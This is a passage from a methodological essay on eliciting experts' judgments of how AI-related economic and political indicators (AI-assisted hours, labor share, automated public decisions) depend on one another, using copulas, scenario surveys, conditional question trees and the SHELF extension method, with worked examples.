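Experts can break this judgment into pieces by using an outside factor, or auxiliary variable. They estimate its correlation with each indicator, so ten indicators need ten answers. Suppose the factor is the pace of AI progress and, on the scale of a normal copula, its correlation is 0.8 with AI-assisted hours, 0.6 with income not paid to workers and 0.7 with automated public decisions. If nothing else connects the indicators, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with the factor: 0.48 for hours and income, 0.56 for hours and decisions, and 0.42 for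 income and decisions.

Something other than AI progress may also connect the indicators. A political backlash, for example, could move two of them at any given pace of progress, so organizers have to ask separately about whatever dependence remains. The driver is also vague, because "AI progress" combines chips, algorithms and money. Werner and colleagues note that an auxiliary variable may stand in for many causes that nobody understands well enough to model one by one, but AI progress still needs a definition as strict as those of the indicators.

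When experts can judge a result but not the quantities that determine it, analysts can work backwards from the result using a method called probabilistic inversion. The method grew out of nuclear safety studies in which experts refused to estimate certain coefficients directly. Werner and colleagues describe one application in which the width of a drifting plume at distance *x* is *Ax*ᴮ. Because the coefficients *A* and *B* have little intuitive meaning, experts gave their uncertainty about the width at several distances, and the analysts inferred a joint distribution for *A* and *B*.

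An AI expert might similarly find it easier to judge the chance that 2050 looks fairly ordinary, with none of the three adverse thresholds passed. If each threshold has a 10% chance of being passed and she puts the chance of an ordinary 2050 at 78%, a normal copula with equal correlations of 0.5 fits her answer. So does a different pattern, in which hours and income have a 6.7% chance of both passing their thresholds and public decisions are independent of both. The chance that all three pass is 1.6% in the first case and 0.7% in the second. Inversion sometimes has no solution and often has many, in which case the analyst needs a rule for choosing one. A common rule is to take the distribution that adds the least information beyond what the expert has said. Her answer is perhaps most useful as a check on correlations obtained in another way.

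### Using an economic model instead

Some economists would simulate the economy instead of asking these questions. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI published GATE, a model of AI automation. In GATE, investment buys computing power, which together with better algorithms determines the fraction of tasks that AI can do. Automating tasks raises output, and some of that output pays for more computing power. To estimate dependence with such a model, an analyst would run it thousands of times with different inputs, record automation and the labor share in 2050 for each run, and compute their rank correlation across runs.

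There is a strong case for deriving correlations from a model when it includes the relevant indicators. The model ensures that wages and other income add up to output, a constraint that experts answering one question at a time can easily forget. It also accounts for delays and feedback year by year, and a critic can trace a surprising correlation to the assumption that caused it.

The analyst still has to choose a distribution for every uncertain input, such as how readily AI can substitute for workers or how fast algorithms improve, and say whether those inputs depend on each other. This is a version of the auxiliary-variable approach in which equations connect the inputs to the indicators, so it still relies on expert judgment about the inputs. The equations may also make indicators look too closely related. If the labor share in a model depends only on automation and a few fixed parameters,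 the runs will show a near-perfect relation between automation and the labor share. That is implausible for the real economy, where unions, tax law and trade also affect pay.

GATE also doesn't model benefit offices, elections or protests, so it can't be used to estimate the link between lost wages and automated government, on which the argument over gradual disempowerment mostly depends. It measures automation as the fraction of tasks that AI performs, not the share of human hours that AI assists. A sensible compromise is to show experts the model's results for automation and the labor share, let them adjust for what it omits, and elicit both links to public services without using the model.

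### Cutting the number of questions

With *n* indicators there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three indicators have 3 pairs and ten have 45. At ten minutes a question, 45 pairs would take an expert seven and a half hours, and the later answers would probably be of little use. Organizers need a quick way to find the links that matter.

Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, is one way to choose which links to ask about. Experts fill in a matrix, scoring how much a change in each row's quantity would directly affect each column's. The scores below are invented and run from -3 to 3.

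| If this is higher than expected | Effect on AI-assisted hours | Effect on income not paid to workers | Effect on automated public decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| AI-assisted hours | | 1 | 0 |
| Income not paid to workers | 0 | | 1 |
| Automated public decisions | 0 | 0 | |

Influence has a direction, so ten indicators have 90 possible links between them, twice the number of pairs. But scoring each link roughly may take only half a minute. If 12 links score high enough to warrant a full question, the whole exercise would take under three hours.

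Two indicators can be correlated even when their scores are zero in both directions. This is true of AI-assisted hours and automated decisions, which are linked by the shared driver in the first row. An organizer who left that row out would wrongly conclude that the pair was independent. The matrix should therefore include any shared driver that experts mention, even one that nobody plans to forecast for its own sake, such as public attitudes to AI.

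A link diagram shows the same information as a picture, with a line or arrow for each link that survives. Drawing one could encourage two errors that Werner and colleagues list in their 2018 chapter. People see correlations that match a false belief they already held, and they overestimate how likely one thing is given another when they think the second causes the first, as an arrow suggests. The chapter's remedies include prompting experts to think of alternative scenarios and recruiting people from different backgrounds. A labor economist and a former benefits administrator will probably draw different diagrams, and a link that either of them considers important should stay in.

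The number of questions can rise again when several arrows point at one indicator. If three causes may each be present or absent, a full description needs a probability for each of the eight combinations. With a shortcut called the leaky noisy-OR model, experts give only four numbers, which are the probability that each cause alone would produce the effect and a background probability for causes outside the diagram. Werner and colleagues' 2017 review describes an experiment by Adam Zagorecki and Marek Druzdzel in which participants learned from a simulation what made an imaginary rock defy gravity. Their estimates were more accurate with this shortcut than when they gave every conditional probability directly. The shortcut assumes that each cause works independently of the others, which is often untrue in politics. For example, a government might keep its caseworkers if it had only cheap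 software or only a budget crisis, but lay them off if it had both.

Leaving a line out of the diagram is also a forecast. Suppose the diagram connects hours to income and income to automated decisions, with correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 on the normal scale, but has no line between hours and decisions. The missing line means that once income is known, knowing hours doesn't help predict decisions, which implies a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between them. Bayesian networks use the same reasoning to build a large joint distribution from a few links. It is worth asking about one unconnected pair. If an expert puts the correlation between hours and decisions at 0.6 instead of 0.3, the diagram is missing a link or a driver, and she can usually say which.

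## Asking for forecasts under AI-progress scenarios

The pace of AI progress affects all three indicators, so organizers can learn something about how the indicators move together by asking for forecasts at several speeds of progress. They describe a few scenarios and ask each expert how likely each one is. The expert then forecasts every indicator under each scenario, assuming it has come true. If she expects both AI-assisted hours and the share of income not paid to workers to be higher under fast progress, her forecasts reveal part of the dependence between them without her having to estimate a correlation.

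The method also takes less work from experts. With three scenarios and ten indicators, they give 30 medians instead of answering 45 harder questions, one for each pair of indicators.

### A survey with three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Its three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030:

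- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- Rapid: AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and shrinks years of research to months or days. Robots can work in any home or factory.

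An ability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The scenarios don't specify how widely people use these abilities. This suits a study of dependence because a scenario that included wide adoption would partly determine the hours indicator by definition.

No scenario will match 2030 exactly, so the survey asked for the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from the end of 2030, would most often pick each scenario as the best match. This wording makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Respondents also saw that an earlier group of experts had given the rapid scenario an average probability of 22.3%, which may have influenced their answers.

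The economists gave these answers. The first row contains average probabilities and the others contain medians across economists.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Work hours assisted by AI, 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% |
| Labor share, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045 to 2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
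| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

The other groups gave similar probabilities, with averages for the rapid scenario ranging from 12.6% (superforecasters) to 18.1% (the public). They differed more about its effects. In the rapid scenario, superforecasters expected AI to assist only 33% of work hours in 2050, and the AI specialists expected a labor share of 40%.

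These samples are small. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and those who took part were younger and more often European than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to experienced and North American economists. This alone lowered the rapid-scenario median for labor force participation (the last row) from 58% to 55%.

The survey asked for 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for five outcomes: GDP growth, labor force participation, unemployment, household income and the richest tenth's share of wealth. But it asked for all three quantiles only in the rapid scenario and with no scenario assumed. For AI-assisted hours and the labor share, it asked only for medians, so the answers show how the median forecast shifts between scenarios but not how far the outcome might be from that median. The survey did not ask about automated public-service decisions.

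The forecasts are also becoming outdated. The survey showed respondents a labor share of 55.5% for 2025, and the median economist expected 54.3% in 2030. The latest official figure is 52.8%, already below that forecast. Data revisions may account for some of the gap, but economists asked today would probably start from a lower number.

### Checking that the answers fit together

Since one of the three scenarios must happen, an expert's overall median forecast has to lie between her lowest and highest scenario medians. Karger and colleagues emailed experts whose answers broke this rule and let them revise. They dropped an expert's forecasts for that outcome and year if she left her answer unchanged. Revising and dropping answers changed the group medians very little.

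They ran six other checks but excluded nobody for failing them. One was meant to compare the overall forecast with the probability-weighted average of the scenario forecasts. As printed, it flags only gaps of more than five times the forecast, which are impossible when the forecast is a labor share of 50%. The threshold may be a misprint for 5%. A more sensitive check would be useful, and the economists as a group would pass it. Their scenario medians average 39.5% for AI-assisted hours and 50.1% for the labor share, close to the overall medians of 40% and 50%. The match need not be exact, because averaging scenario medians, unlike averaging means, doesn't generally give the overall figure.

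Two of the checks are risky because they may influence the direction of effect that experts report, which is what the organizers of an exercise about dependence need to learn. They flagged experts whose forecasts did not rise or fall steadily from the slow scenario to the rapid one, or whose direction contradicted that of more than 85% of respondents. An economist who thinks AI will raise the labor share would get an email asking whether she meant it. Karger and colleagues told experts that they could keep such answers, but some may have changed them anyway. Asking every expert to explain the direction they forecast, including those who agree with the majority, would be safer.

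Only one check compared different outcomes. It flagged experts whose forecasts for the unemployment rate and the shares of three types of job added up to more than 100%.

Another test compares the spread of an expert's forecast within a scenario to the spread of her overall forecast. Suppose she gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance, and her forecast of GDP growth in that scenario has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The scenario then contributes at least 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the variance of her overall forecast. If her overall forecast has a standard deviation of 1 point, its variance is only 1, and no probability distribution fits her answers because the other scenarios can't contribute negative variance.

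Such failures were common. Karger and colleagues state that 11 to 21% of economists' fitted distributions were incoherent, depending on the outcome and year, though their appendix lists only 6 to 16% as dropped. For the public, up to 42% were dropped. Some of these failures may come from the curves the researchers fitted to three quantiles rather than from the experts' beliefs. Organizers can avoid most of the problem by asking for quantiles in every scenario, computing the overall forecast from them, and showing it to experts while they can still change their answers.

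### The law of total covariance

Covariance is correlation before one divides by the two standard deviations. For two indicators *X* and *Y* and a scenario *S*, the law of total covariance splits it into two parts:

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = E[Cov(*X*, *Y* | *S*)] + Cov(E[*X* | *S*], E[*Y* | *S*]).

The first part is the covariance between the two indicators within each scenario, averaged over the scenarios. It measures the dependence that remains once the scenario is known. The second part measures how the indicators' means move together from one scenario to the next.

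The economists' answers are enough to estimate the second part for AI-assisted hours and income not paid to workers (100% minus the labor share), if we use medians instead of means. The averages over the scenarios are 39.5% for the hours and 49.9% for the income.

| Scenario | Hours, distance from average | Income, distance from average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | -14.52 | -1.93 | 27.99 |
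| Moderate | 5.18 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Rapid | 22.48 | 5.07 | 114.03 |

Weighting the products by the scenario probabilities gives a covariance of 26.9. The scenario medians have standard deviations of 12.84 and 2.245 points, so their correlation is 26.9 / (12.84 × 2.245) = 0.93. With the labor share itself, the correlation would be -0.93.

The correlation of 0.93 should not be reported as the economists' view of how the two indicators are related, mainly because it leaves out any variation within a scenario. A high number was also close to inevitable with so few scenarios. Two scenarios always give a correlation of exactly 1 or -1, unless an indicator doesn't change at all. With three scenarios at these probabilities, any two indicators that both rise from slow to moderate to rapid have a correlation of at least 0.32, and their rankings agree perfectly.

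### How little the scenarios explain

How much the second part matters depends on how much of each indicator's variance the scenarios explain. If they explain a share *b* of the variance, the total correlation is

*r* = *r*_between √(*b*_X *b*_Y) + *r*_within √((1 − *b*_X)(1 − *b*_Y)),

where *r*_between is the correlation of the scenario means and *r*_within is the average within-scenario covariance, scaled to run from -1 to 1.

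Karger and colleagues estimated these shares for the outcomes with quantiles. For 2050, the scenarios explain 5.3% of the variance in economists' forecasts of GDP growth and 3.7% for labor force participation. The correlation between these two outcomes across the three scenario medians is -1.00 to two decimal places. But if the outcomes were independent within each scenario, their total correlation would be -√(0.053 × 0.037), or -0.04. Any within-scenario correlation is multiplied by 0.955 and added to this figure, so a within-scenario correlation of -0.5 would make the total -0.52, and one of 0.5 would make it 0.43.

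The scenarios explain so little because their effects are small next to the uncertainty within each scenario. The published variances imply that the rapid scenario raises mean GDP growth by about 1.6 points and lowers mean participation by about 4 points. Within the scenarios, the standard deviation is 2 to 3 points for growth and 6 to 8 points for participation. The scenarios also stop at 2030, which leaves 20 years in which adoption, politics, aging and further AI progress could still affect the outcomes.

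This finding applies to the economists' answers, not to scenarios in general. In an example invented by Karger and colleagues, two forecasters expect growth of 6% or 8% under rapid progress and 2% to 2.4% otherwise, with standard deviations below 1 point. The scenarios explain 89% of the variance in that example.

The calculation was mainly meant to settle what forecasters disagree about. The economist Cunningham had argued that they disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found the reverse. For participation in 2050, differences between economists' forecasts within the scenarios account for 39.7% of the variance, while differences in the probabilities they assigned to the scenarios account for only 0.2%. Some of the 39.7% may still be disagreement about AI, because two people can imagine different abilities when they read "rapid". Respondents who departed from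 the scenario descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

### How far to trust the -0.04

The calculation rests on several simplifications. The survey had no quantiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so the researchers merged the two and inferred their combined spread from the other answers. A rough check that keeps all three scenarios, using their medians and original probabilities, gives shares of 5.8% for growth and 4.6% for participation. The scenarios' contribution to the correlation is then -0.05.

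The estimates also depend on the fitted curves, which were normal for growth and beta (a flexible curve confined between two limits) for participation. Excluding incoherent answers probably made the scenarios look less important, because experts who think rapid progress is likely are more prone to give answers that imply a negative variance. The published variances imply that the average probability of the rapid scenario was about 11% in the growth calculation and 12% in the participation calculation, compared with 14% in the full sample.

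The most serious limit is that the calculation pools the economists' forecasts. Its within-scenario variance combines each person's uncertainty with the differences between people, and economists who differ on growth also tend to differ on participation. Under rapid progress, those who expect growth of at least 5% by 2030 have a median forecast of 46.6% for participation in 2050, compared with 58% for the rest. Pooling can therefore create a correlation that no single economist believes in. The figure of -0.04 shows how little the scenarios contribute to the correlation, but it is not an estimate of the total.

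Nobody has the variances of hours and income, so an analyst would have to assume them. The invented expert's 5% and 95% quantiles for income not paid to workers were 39% and 65%, which imply a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the standard deviation for hours is 20 points, the scenarios explain 41% of the variance of hours and 8% of the variance of income. They contribute 26.9 / (20 × 8) = 0.17 to the correlation, and the within-scenario correlation has a weight of 0.74. The same scenario medians are therefore compatible with a total correlation of 0.54 if the within-scenario correlation is 0.5, and of -0.20 if it is -0.5.

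### Updating the probabilities

Scenario forecasts are easy to update when only the outlook for AI changes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In February 2026 it ran a shorter version of the original survey. The median economist in LEAP gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the original survey. Forecasts under a given scenario differed much less. Under rapid progress, the median economist in LEAP expected growth of 3.0% by 2030, compared with 3.3% in the original.

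The two samples had different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. If the scenario probabilities do go out of date faster than the forecasts under each scenario, organizers can ask for new probabilities often and new forecasts only occasionally. LEAP economists' median probabilities were 25%, 50% and 20%. With these scaled to add up to 100%, the average for AI-assisted hours in 2050 rises from 39.5% to 43%, while the correlation across scenarios stays about the same, at 0.94.

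The panel's eighth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was the first to repeat an earlier question, which asked about AI's impact on society by 2040. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth, which included democratic backsliding, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, on health, lifespan and wealth. Backsliding is closer to the political side of gradual disempowerment than anything in the economic survey. The panel already forecasts both backsliding and economic outcomes, so it could ask members how their backsliding forecasts would change if the labor share fell sharply.

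### Dependence within a scenario

Suppose an expert gives each of the three adverse thresholds a 4% chance of being passed under slow progress, 9% under moderate progress and 30% under rapid progress. With the economists' scenario probabilities, each threshold again has a 10% chance overall. The chance that all three are passed depends on how she thinks the indicators are related within each scenario.

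| Within each scenario, the indicators are | All three pass |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.4% |
| Linked by a normal copula, correlations of 0.5 | 2.2% |
| In lockstep | 10% |

Assuming independence within each scenario gives a joint chance of 0.4%, four times the 0.1% from multiplying the overall chances, so the scenarios capture some of the dependence. But other patterns of dependence within the scenarios could still put the joint chance anywhere from 0 to 10%, the same range as with separate forecasts. The scenarios would lower the upper limit only if the chances of crossing the thresholds changed differently with AI progress.

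Dependence within a scenario can also have the opposite sign from dependence between scenarios. Economists expect both AI-assisted hours and income not paid to workers to be higher under rapid progress. Within the rapid scenario, however, the two could be negatively related, because AI-assisted hours fall when AI takes over work it used to assist with.

Economists' written reasons for their forecasts also differ on whether growth and workforce participation would move together. Some thought a mass exit from the workforce could hold back GDP under rapid progress, in which case growth and participation would fall together. Another thought AI might make people so rich that they would choose leisure, which would link high growth to low participation. Both views are compatible with the same median forecasts.

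The design therefore needs another kind of question, asked within a scenario: "Suppose AI progress was rapid. In that scenario, you expect AI to assist 62% of work hours in 2050 and 55% of income not to go to workers. You now learn that AI assists 75% of work hours. What share of income do you now expect not to go to workers?" An expert who stays at 55% sees little dependence beyond what the scenario already explains. One who moves to 60% thinks something else connects the two, perhaps how readily firms adopt AI or how well labor law protects pay, and the organizers should ask her what it is.

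Asking this for three pairs in three scenarios takes nine questions. If time is short, the rapid scenario should come first because it accounts for about two thirds of the 2.2% in the table's middle row, even though its probability is only 14%.

### Conditional question trees

In a conditional question tree, experts express within-scenario dependence through a series of yes-or-no forecasts. The first question is which scenario happens, and each later question assumes an answer to every earlier one. The Forecasting Research Institute used such trees in 2024 to look for questions whose answers would change experts' minds about the risks of AI.

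For the three thresholds, an expert might first give the chance that more than 60% of income does not go to workers. She then assumes this happens and gives the chance that software alone makes more than half of public-service decisions. Finally, she assumes both happen and gives the chance that AI assists more than 90% of work hours. The answers below are invented.

| Scenario | Income passes | Decisions pass, given income | Hours pass, given both | All three pass |
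|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (38.6%) | 4% | 25% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Moderate (47.4%) | 9% | 35% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Rapid (14.0%) | 30% | 55% | 70% | 11.6% |

Multiplying along each row and weighting by the scenario probabilities gives a 2.5% chance that all three indicators pass their thresholds. She needed nine answers plus two scenario probabilities, since the third follows from the other two. A full tree, which also covers the branches where a threshold is missed, would take 23 numbers. The short version is enough for someone who only wants the probability of the worst combination. Unlike pairwise questions, it covers all three indicators at once without assuming a copula.

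Multiplying the answers also multiplies their errors, so if each of the three chances in a row is a fifth too high, their product is 73% too high. Long trees are especially vulnerable to this, and a vivid story may lead the expert to overestimate every step. Organizers can test for it by asking about the same thresholds in a different order, starting with hours, which should give the same product. If one order gives 2.5% and the other 6%, the expert can go through the branches and find the one she misjudged.

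A tree also discards a lot of detail, because a labor share of 39% and one of 15% both count as passing the threshold. An expert who thinks the size of the fall affects public services has to answer in quantiles instead.

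## Asking for one indicator's quantiles given another's value

A conditional quantile is a quantile of one indicator given a stated value of another. For example, an expert whose median for the US labor share in 2050 is 52% might lower it to 44% if she learned that AI assists 90% of work hours. Her answer keeps the detail that a yes-or-no tree discards, and she can give it without knowing what a correlation is. The 2017 review by Werner and colleagues cites earlier work that found conditional medians reliable and easy to judge.

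Economists know the labor share better than the share of income not paid to workers, so it makes sense to ask about the labor share and let the analyst reverse the sign of the correlation afterwards.

### The questions in order

The expert first gives a marginal forecast for the conditioning indicator, here AI-assisted hours. Suppose her 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles are 20%, 36%, 55%, 74% and 90% of hours. The organizers can use these five values as conditions, because they span most of the futures she considers possible. If time is short, the lowest, middle and highest values are enough.

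The interviewers start with the middle value: "It is 2052, and you are reading the final figures for 2050. AI assisted 55% of work hours that year. You know nothing else about how 2050 turned out. Name a labor share that the true figure is as likely to be above as below." They then repeat the question with 20%, 90%, 36% and 74% of hours, in that order. The large jumps make it harder for the expert to reach each answer by slightly adjusting her previous one.

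The next questions are about spread: "Suppose again that AI assisted 90% of work hours. What labor share do you think the true figure has only a 10% chance of falling below? What labor share do you think it has only a 10% chance of exceeding?" It is enough to ask these questions for the lowest, middle and highest conditions. The answers below are invented.

| AI-assisted hours in 2050 | Median labor share | 10% to 90% range |
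|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 49% to 62% |
| 36% | 54% | |
| 55% | 52% | 41% to 58% |
| 74% | 48% | |
| 90% | 44% | 33% to 53% |

The analyst draws straight lines between these answers to interpolate. If AI assists 82% of hours, halfway between the last two conditions, the median labor share is 46%. Below 20% or above 90%, the line is a guess, and a fifth of her futures lie there, including those in which AI assists almost all work. An organizer who cares most about such futures should add a condition at 95% or 98%.

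The last step is to show her the marginal forecast that her answers imply. The analyst draws a value for hours from her forecast, draws a labor share from the conditional distribution at that value, and repeats this several thousand times. These labor shares should roughly match the forecast she gave directly, which had 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 35%, 52% and 61%, and for the answers in the table they do.

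This method takes 11 answers for one pair of indicators, while asking for a correlation takes only one. But because one indicator's median can rise and then fall as the other indicator's value increases, the answers can capture hump-shaped relations that a rank correlation misses.

### The extension method and an asthma drug

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a free package of templates, advice and software for elicitation workshops. It includes instructions for a very similar procedure, called the extension method. In a SHELF workshop, each expert answers privately, the group discusses the differences, and the experts then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them.

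The extension method asks for fewer judgments about spread. The experts give a full conditional distribution at the median of the conditioning quantity and only medians at its other values. The analyst then has to decide how the distribution changes as its median moves. An app that Jeremy Oakley describes in *Elicitation with the extension method* plots the implied marginal distribution and the conditional distribution at any value the facilitator picks. SHELF also offers a version for a conditioning quantity that takes only a few separate values, which would suit AI-progress scenarios.

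Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, used both the extension method and a copula method to assess fevipiprant, an asthma drug that Novartis was developing. Three quantities mattered, each an average over eligible patients and relative to a placebo:

- the reduction in eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in patients' phlegm;
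- the reduction in moderate to severe asthma attacks;
- the increase in the volume of air that patients can breathe out in one second, a standard measure of lung function.

Earlier trials had measured eosinophils but not attacks. The researchers therefore used trial data to forecast the reduction in eosinophils, with a median of 66% and an 80% interval from 52% to 76%. They then asked experts about attacks given a particular reduction in eosinophils. Five Novartis employees met for four hours in July 2019. The final trials were almost complete, but nobody at the workshop knew the results.

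The facilitator first asked how much attacks would likely fall if the drug cut eosinophils by 65%, because a round number is easier to imagine than 66%. After discussion, the group gave a 30% chance that attacks would fall by less than 25%, a 50% chance that they would fall by less than 35%, and a 30% chance that they would fall by more than 40%. The fitted curve had a median of 33.4% and a 90% interval from 11.9% to 55.8%. The experts then gave their median reduction in attacks for eosinophil reductions of 50%, 75%, 60% and 70%, in that order. Holzhauer and colleagues chose this order to limit bias and make people think about each answer afresh.

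The analysts scaled the distribution at 65% in proportion to the median to get the distributions at the other values. The facilitator pointed out that this implied the experts were less uncertain at 50% and more uncertain at 75%, and they confirmed that they were.

The same choice would matter for the labor share. Suppose the expert in the table had given a range only at 55% of hours, where hers runs from 41% to 58%. To estimate her range at 90% of hours, the analyst could shift this one down by 8 points, giving 33% to 50%. Scaling the labor share in proportion to its median gives 35% to 49%, while scaling the share of income not paid to workers gives 31% to 51%. Her own answer at 90% was 33% to 53%. All three methods put the upper end too low because they miss her view that pay could hold up even if AI is everywhere, so it is worth asking for the range at the highest condition too.

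For lung function, the experts gave an ordinary marginal forecast. The researchers linked it to the forecast for attacks with a normal copula, using the experts' judgment that both effects had a 70% chance of falling on the same side of their medians. The experts found this probability hard to judge until the facilitator explained it another way.

Combined with past success rates for similar drugs, these judgments gave fevipiprant a 4% chance of winning approval and meeting Novartis's targets of at least 40% fewer attacks and a lung function gain of at least 120 milliliters. With a target of 30% fewer attacks and no lung function requirement, the chance was 41%. The trials' confidence intervals essentially excluded both targets, and Novartis did not apply for approval.

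Holzhauer and colleagues describe the judgments as closely aligned with the results, though they caution against reading much into one example. The match was better for lung function, where the experts had almost ruled out the target, than for attacks, where they had thought the target reasonably possible. The trials hardly test the dependence, because one drug supplies only one value for each effect. The experts' briefing also included 22 trials of other treatments that had measured both eosinophils and attacks. AI forecasters have no comparable data from economies in which AI assists most work.

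Holzhauer and colleagues recommend the extension method when experts see a natural order between two quantities because one comes first or causes the other, and especially when knowing the first would make the second easier to judge. Without such an order, they recommend the copula method for two or three quantities. This method restricts the shape of the joint distribution, but they think it usually fits well enough.

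By this advice, AI-assisted hours and the labor share suit the extension method, since most people think of AI affecting pay rather than the reverse. The labor share and automated public decisions suit it less well, because lost wages could weaken resistance to automation in government, but a government keen on automation could also change labor law. A third indicator also makes conditioning harder. Five values each for hours and the labor share give 25 combinations to condition on, and few experts will have distinct views about all of them.

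An exercise also needs time for preparation. The fevipiprant assessment took about two months, mostly spent finding a date and assembling the evidence, and the team regretted not sending that evidence to the experts sooner.

### What a normal copula implies

An analyst who assumes a normal copula can work out what the conditional answers should look like for any correlation ρ. Suppose AI-assisted hours end at their *u* quantile. The conditional *p* quantile of the labor share is then at this quantile of the expert's marginal forecast:

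Φ(ρ *z*ᵤ + √(1 − ρ²) *z*ₚ).

Here *z*ᵤ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *u*, and Φ turns such a value back into a probability. *z* is 1.28 for the 90% quantile, 0 for the median, and -1.28 for the 10% quantile.

With ρ = -0.6 and hours at their 90% quantile, the first term is -0.6 × 1.28 = -0.77 and the square root is 0.8. The conditional quantiles of the labor share are then:

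| Conditional quantile | Calculation | Quantile of her marginal forecast | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Φ(-0.77 − 1.03) | 4% | 33% |
| 50% | Φ(-0.77) | 22% | 44% |
| 90% | Φ(-0.77 + 1.03) | 60% | 53% |

The last column comes from fitting half a normal curve on each side of her median of 52%, which allows for the long lower tail. These are the answers she gave for 90% of hours.

The calculation can also be reversed to get the correlation from her answers. Her median of 44% is the 22% quantile of her marginal forecast, so the correlation is -0.77 / 1.28 = -0.6. Each condition except the middle one gives an estimate. If the estimates are similar, one correlation describes her view well. If her answers imply -0.3 when AI use is low and -0.8 when it is high, a normal copula would understate the link when AI use is high, which is the case that matters for gradual disempowerment.

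Clemen and Reilly give a simpler formula that uses Spearman's correlation and no normal curve:

expected rank = 0.5 + ρ × (*u* − 0.5).

A rank here is a value's position in its marginal forecast, from 0 to 1. In their example, an expert is told that a man's height is at the 70th percentile and expects his weight to be at the 60th. The correlation is the weight rank's distance from the median divided by the height rank's distance, or 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. They suggest asking about several heights and fitting a line through the answers.

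The formula needs the average rank, but an expert who gives a median supplies something else. A correlation of -0.6 on the normal scale is a Spearman correlation of -0.58, and at the 90% quantile of hours the formula gives an expected rank of 27% for the labor share. The median is at 22%. An analyst who put 22% into the formula would get a Spearman correlation of -0.70, which is too strong. (The straight line is itself only approximate under a normal copula, but the error here is less than one percentage point.)

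### Too big a shift, or too little narrowing

If hours of AI use are at their 90% quantile, the best guess for the labor share should be less extreme than its 10% quantile, because unions, taxes and trade affect it too. Statisticians call this regression towards the mean, and Werner and colleagues list it among the things that make conditional quantile questions hard. Experts may be tempted to answer with the 10% quantile, which would be right only if nothing but AI use affected the labor share.

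Spread is the other common problem. If the two indicators are related, learning one should leave the expert less uncertain about the other. On the normal scale, a correlation of -0.6 narrows her range by a fifth. But the width in percentage points can be misleading. Her range given 90% of hours is 20 points wide (33% to 53%), the same as the 10% to 90% range of her marginal forecast (39% to 59%). This is because the conditional range lies lower in her lopsided forecast, where the same step on the normal scale covers more percentage points. Given 20% of hours, her range is 13 points wide.

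Both mistakes appear in the implied marginal. The rows below assume that the expert treats every condition in the same way.

| Her answers | Median given 90% of hours | 10% to 90% range | Implied chance of a labor share below 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal copula, correlation -0.6 | 44% | 33% to 53% | 5% |
| Same medians, spread not narrowed | 44% | 31% to 55% | 8% |
| No regression, spread not narrowed | 39% | 26% to 52% | 12% |

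She originally put the chance of a labor share below 35% at 5%, so the last two rows contradict her forecast. On the normal scale, the squared slope of the medians plus the squared conditional spread must equal 1. The sum is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 in the first row but 2 in the last.

Sometimes the original forecast needs to change, rather than the conditional answers. An expert who sees that her conditional answers imply a 12% chance may decide that her original 5% was overconfident, because she had not thought about how bad things could get if AI spread everywhere. The facilitator should show her both forecasts and ask which she finds more believable.

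### An experiment with four ways of asking

Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010), in *Evaluation of elicitation methods to quantify Bayes linear models*, tested conditional questions on 23 postgraduate students at the University of Strathclyde. The experiment compared four techniques, although Werner and colleagues' review counts five. The students judged three pairs of quantities: male and female life expectancy in the same country; the height and weight of male students; and the average distance a type of vehicle travels before it fails and the distance for one observed vehicle.

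The first method, direct calculation, starts from a forecast for *X*. The student says how much her expectation of *Y* would rise if *X* were higher by a given amount, then gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for *Y* with *X* known exactly. Her overall uncertainty about *Y* follows from these answers. In the second method, she states a correlation. The other two methods start from forecasts for both quantities. In adjusted expectation, she learns the value of one and revises her expectation of the other. In adjusted uncertainty, she learns that one turned out exactly as she expected and revises her range for the other.

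Every student agreed that all three relationships were positive but imperfect, so every implied correlation should have been between 0 and 1. Each method produced 69 answers.

| Method | Between 0 and 1 | Zero, one or negative | Impossible | Times preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 67 | 2 | 0 | 27 |
| Stated correlation | 57 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Adjusted expectation | 58 | 11 | 0 | 17 |
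| Adjusted uncertainty | 41 | 25 | 3 | 7 |

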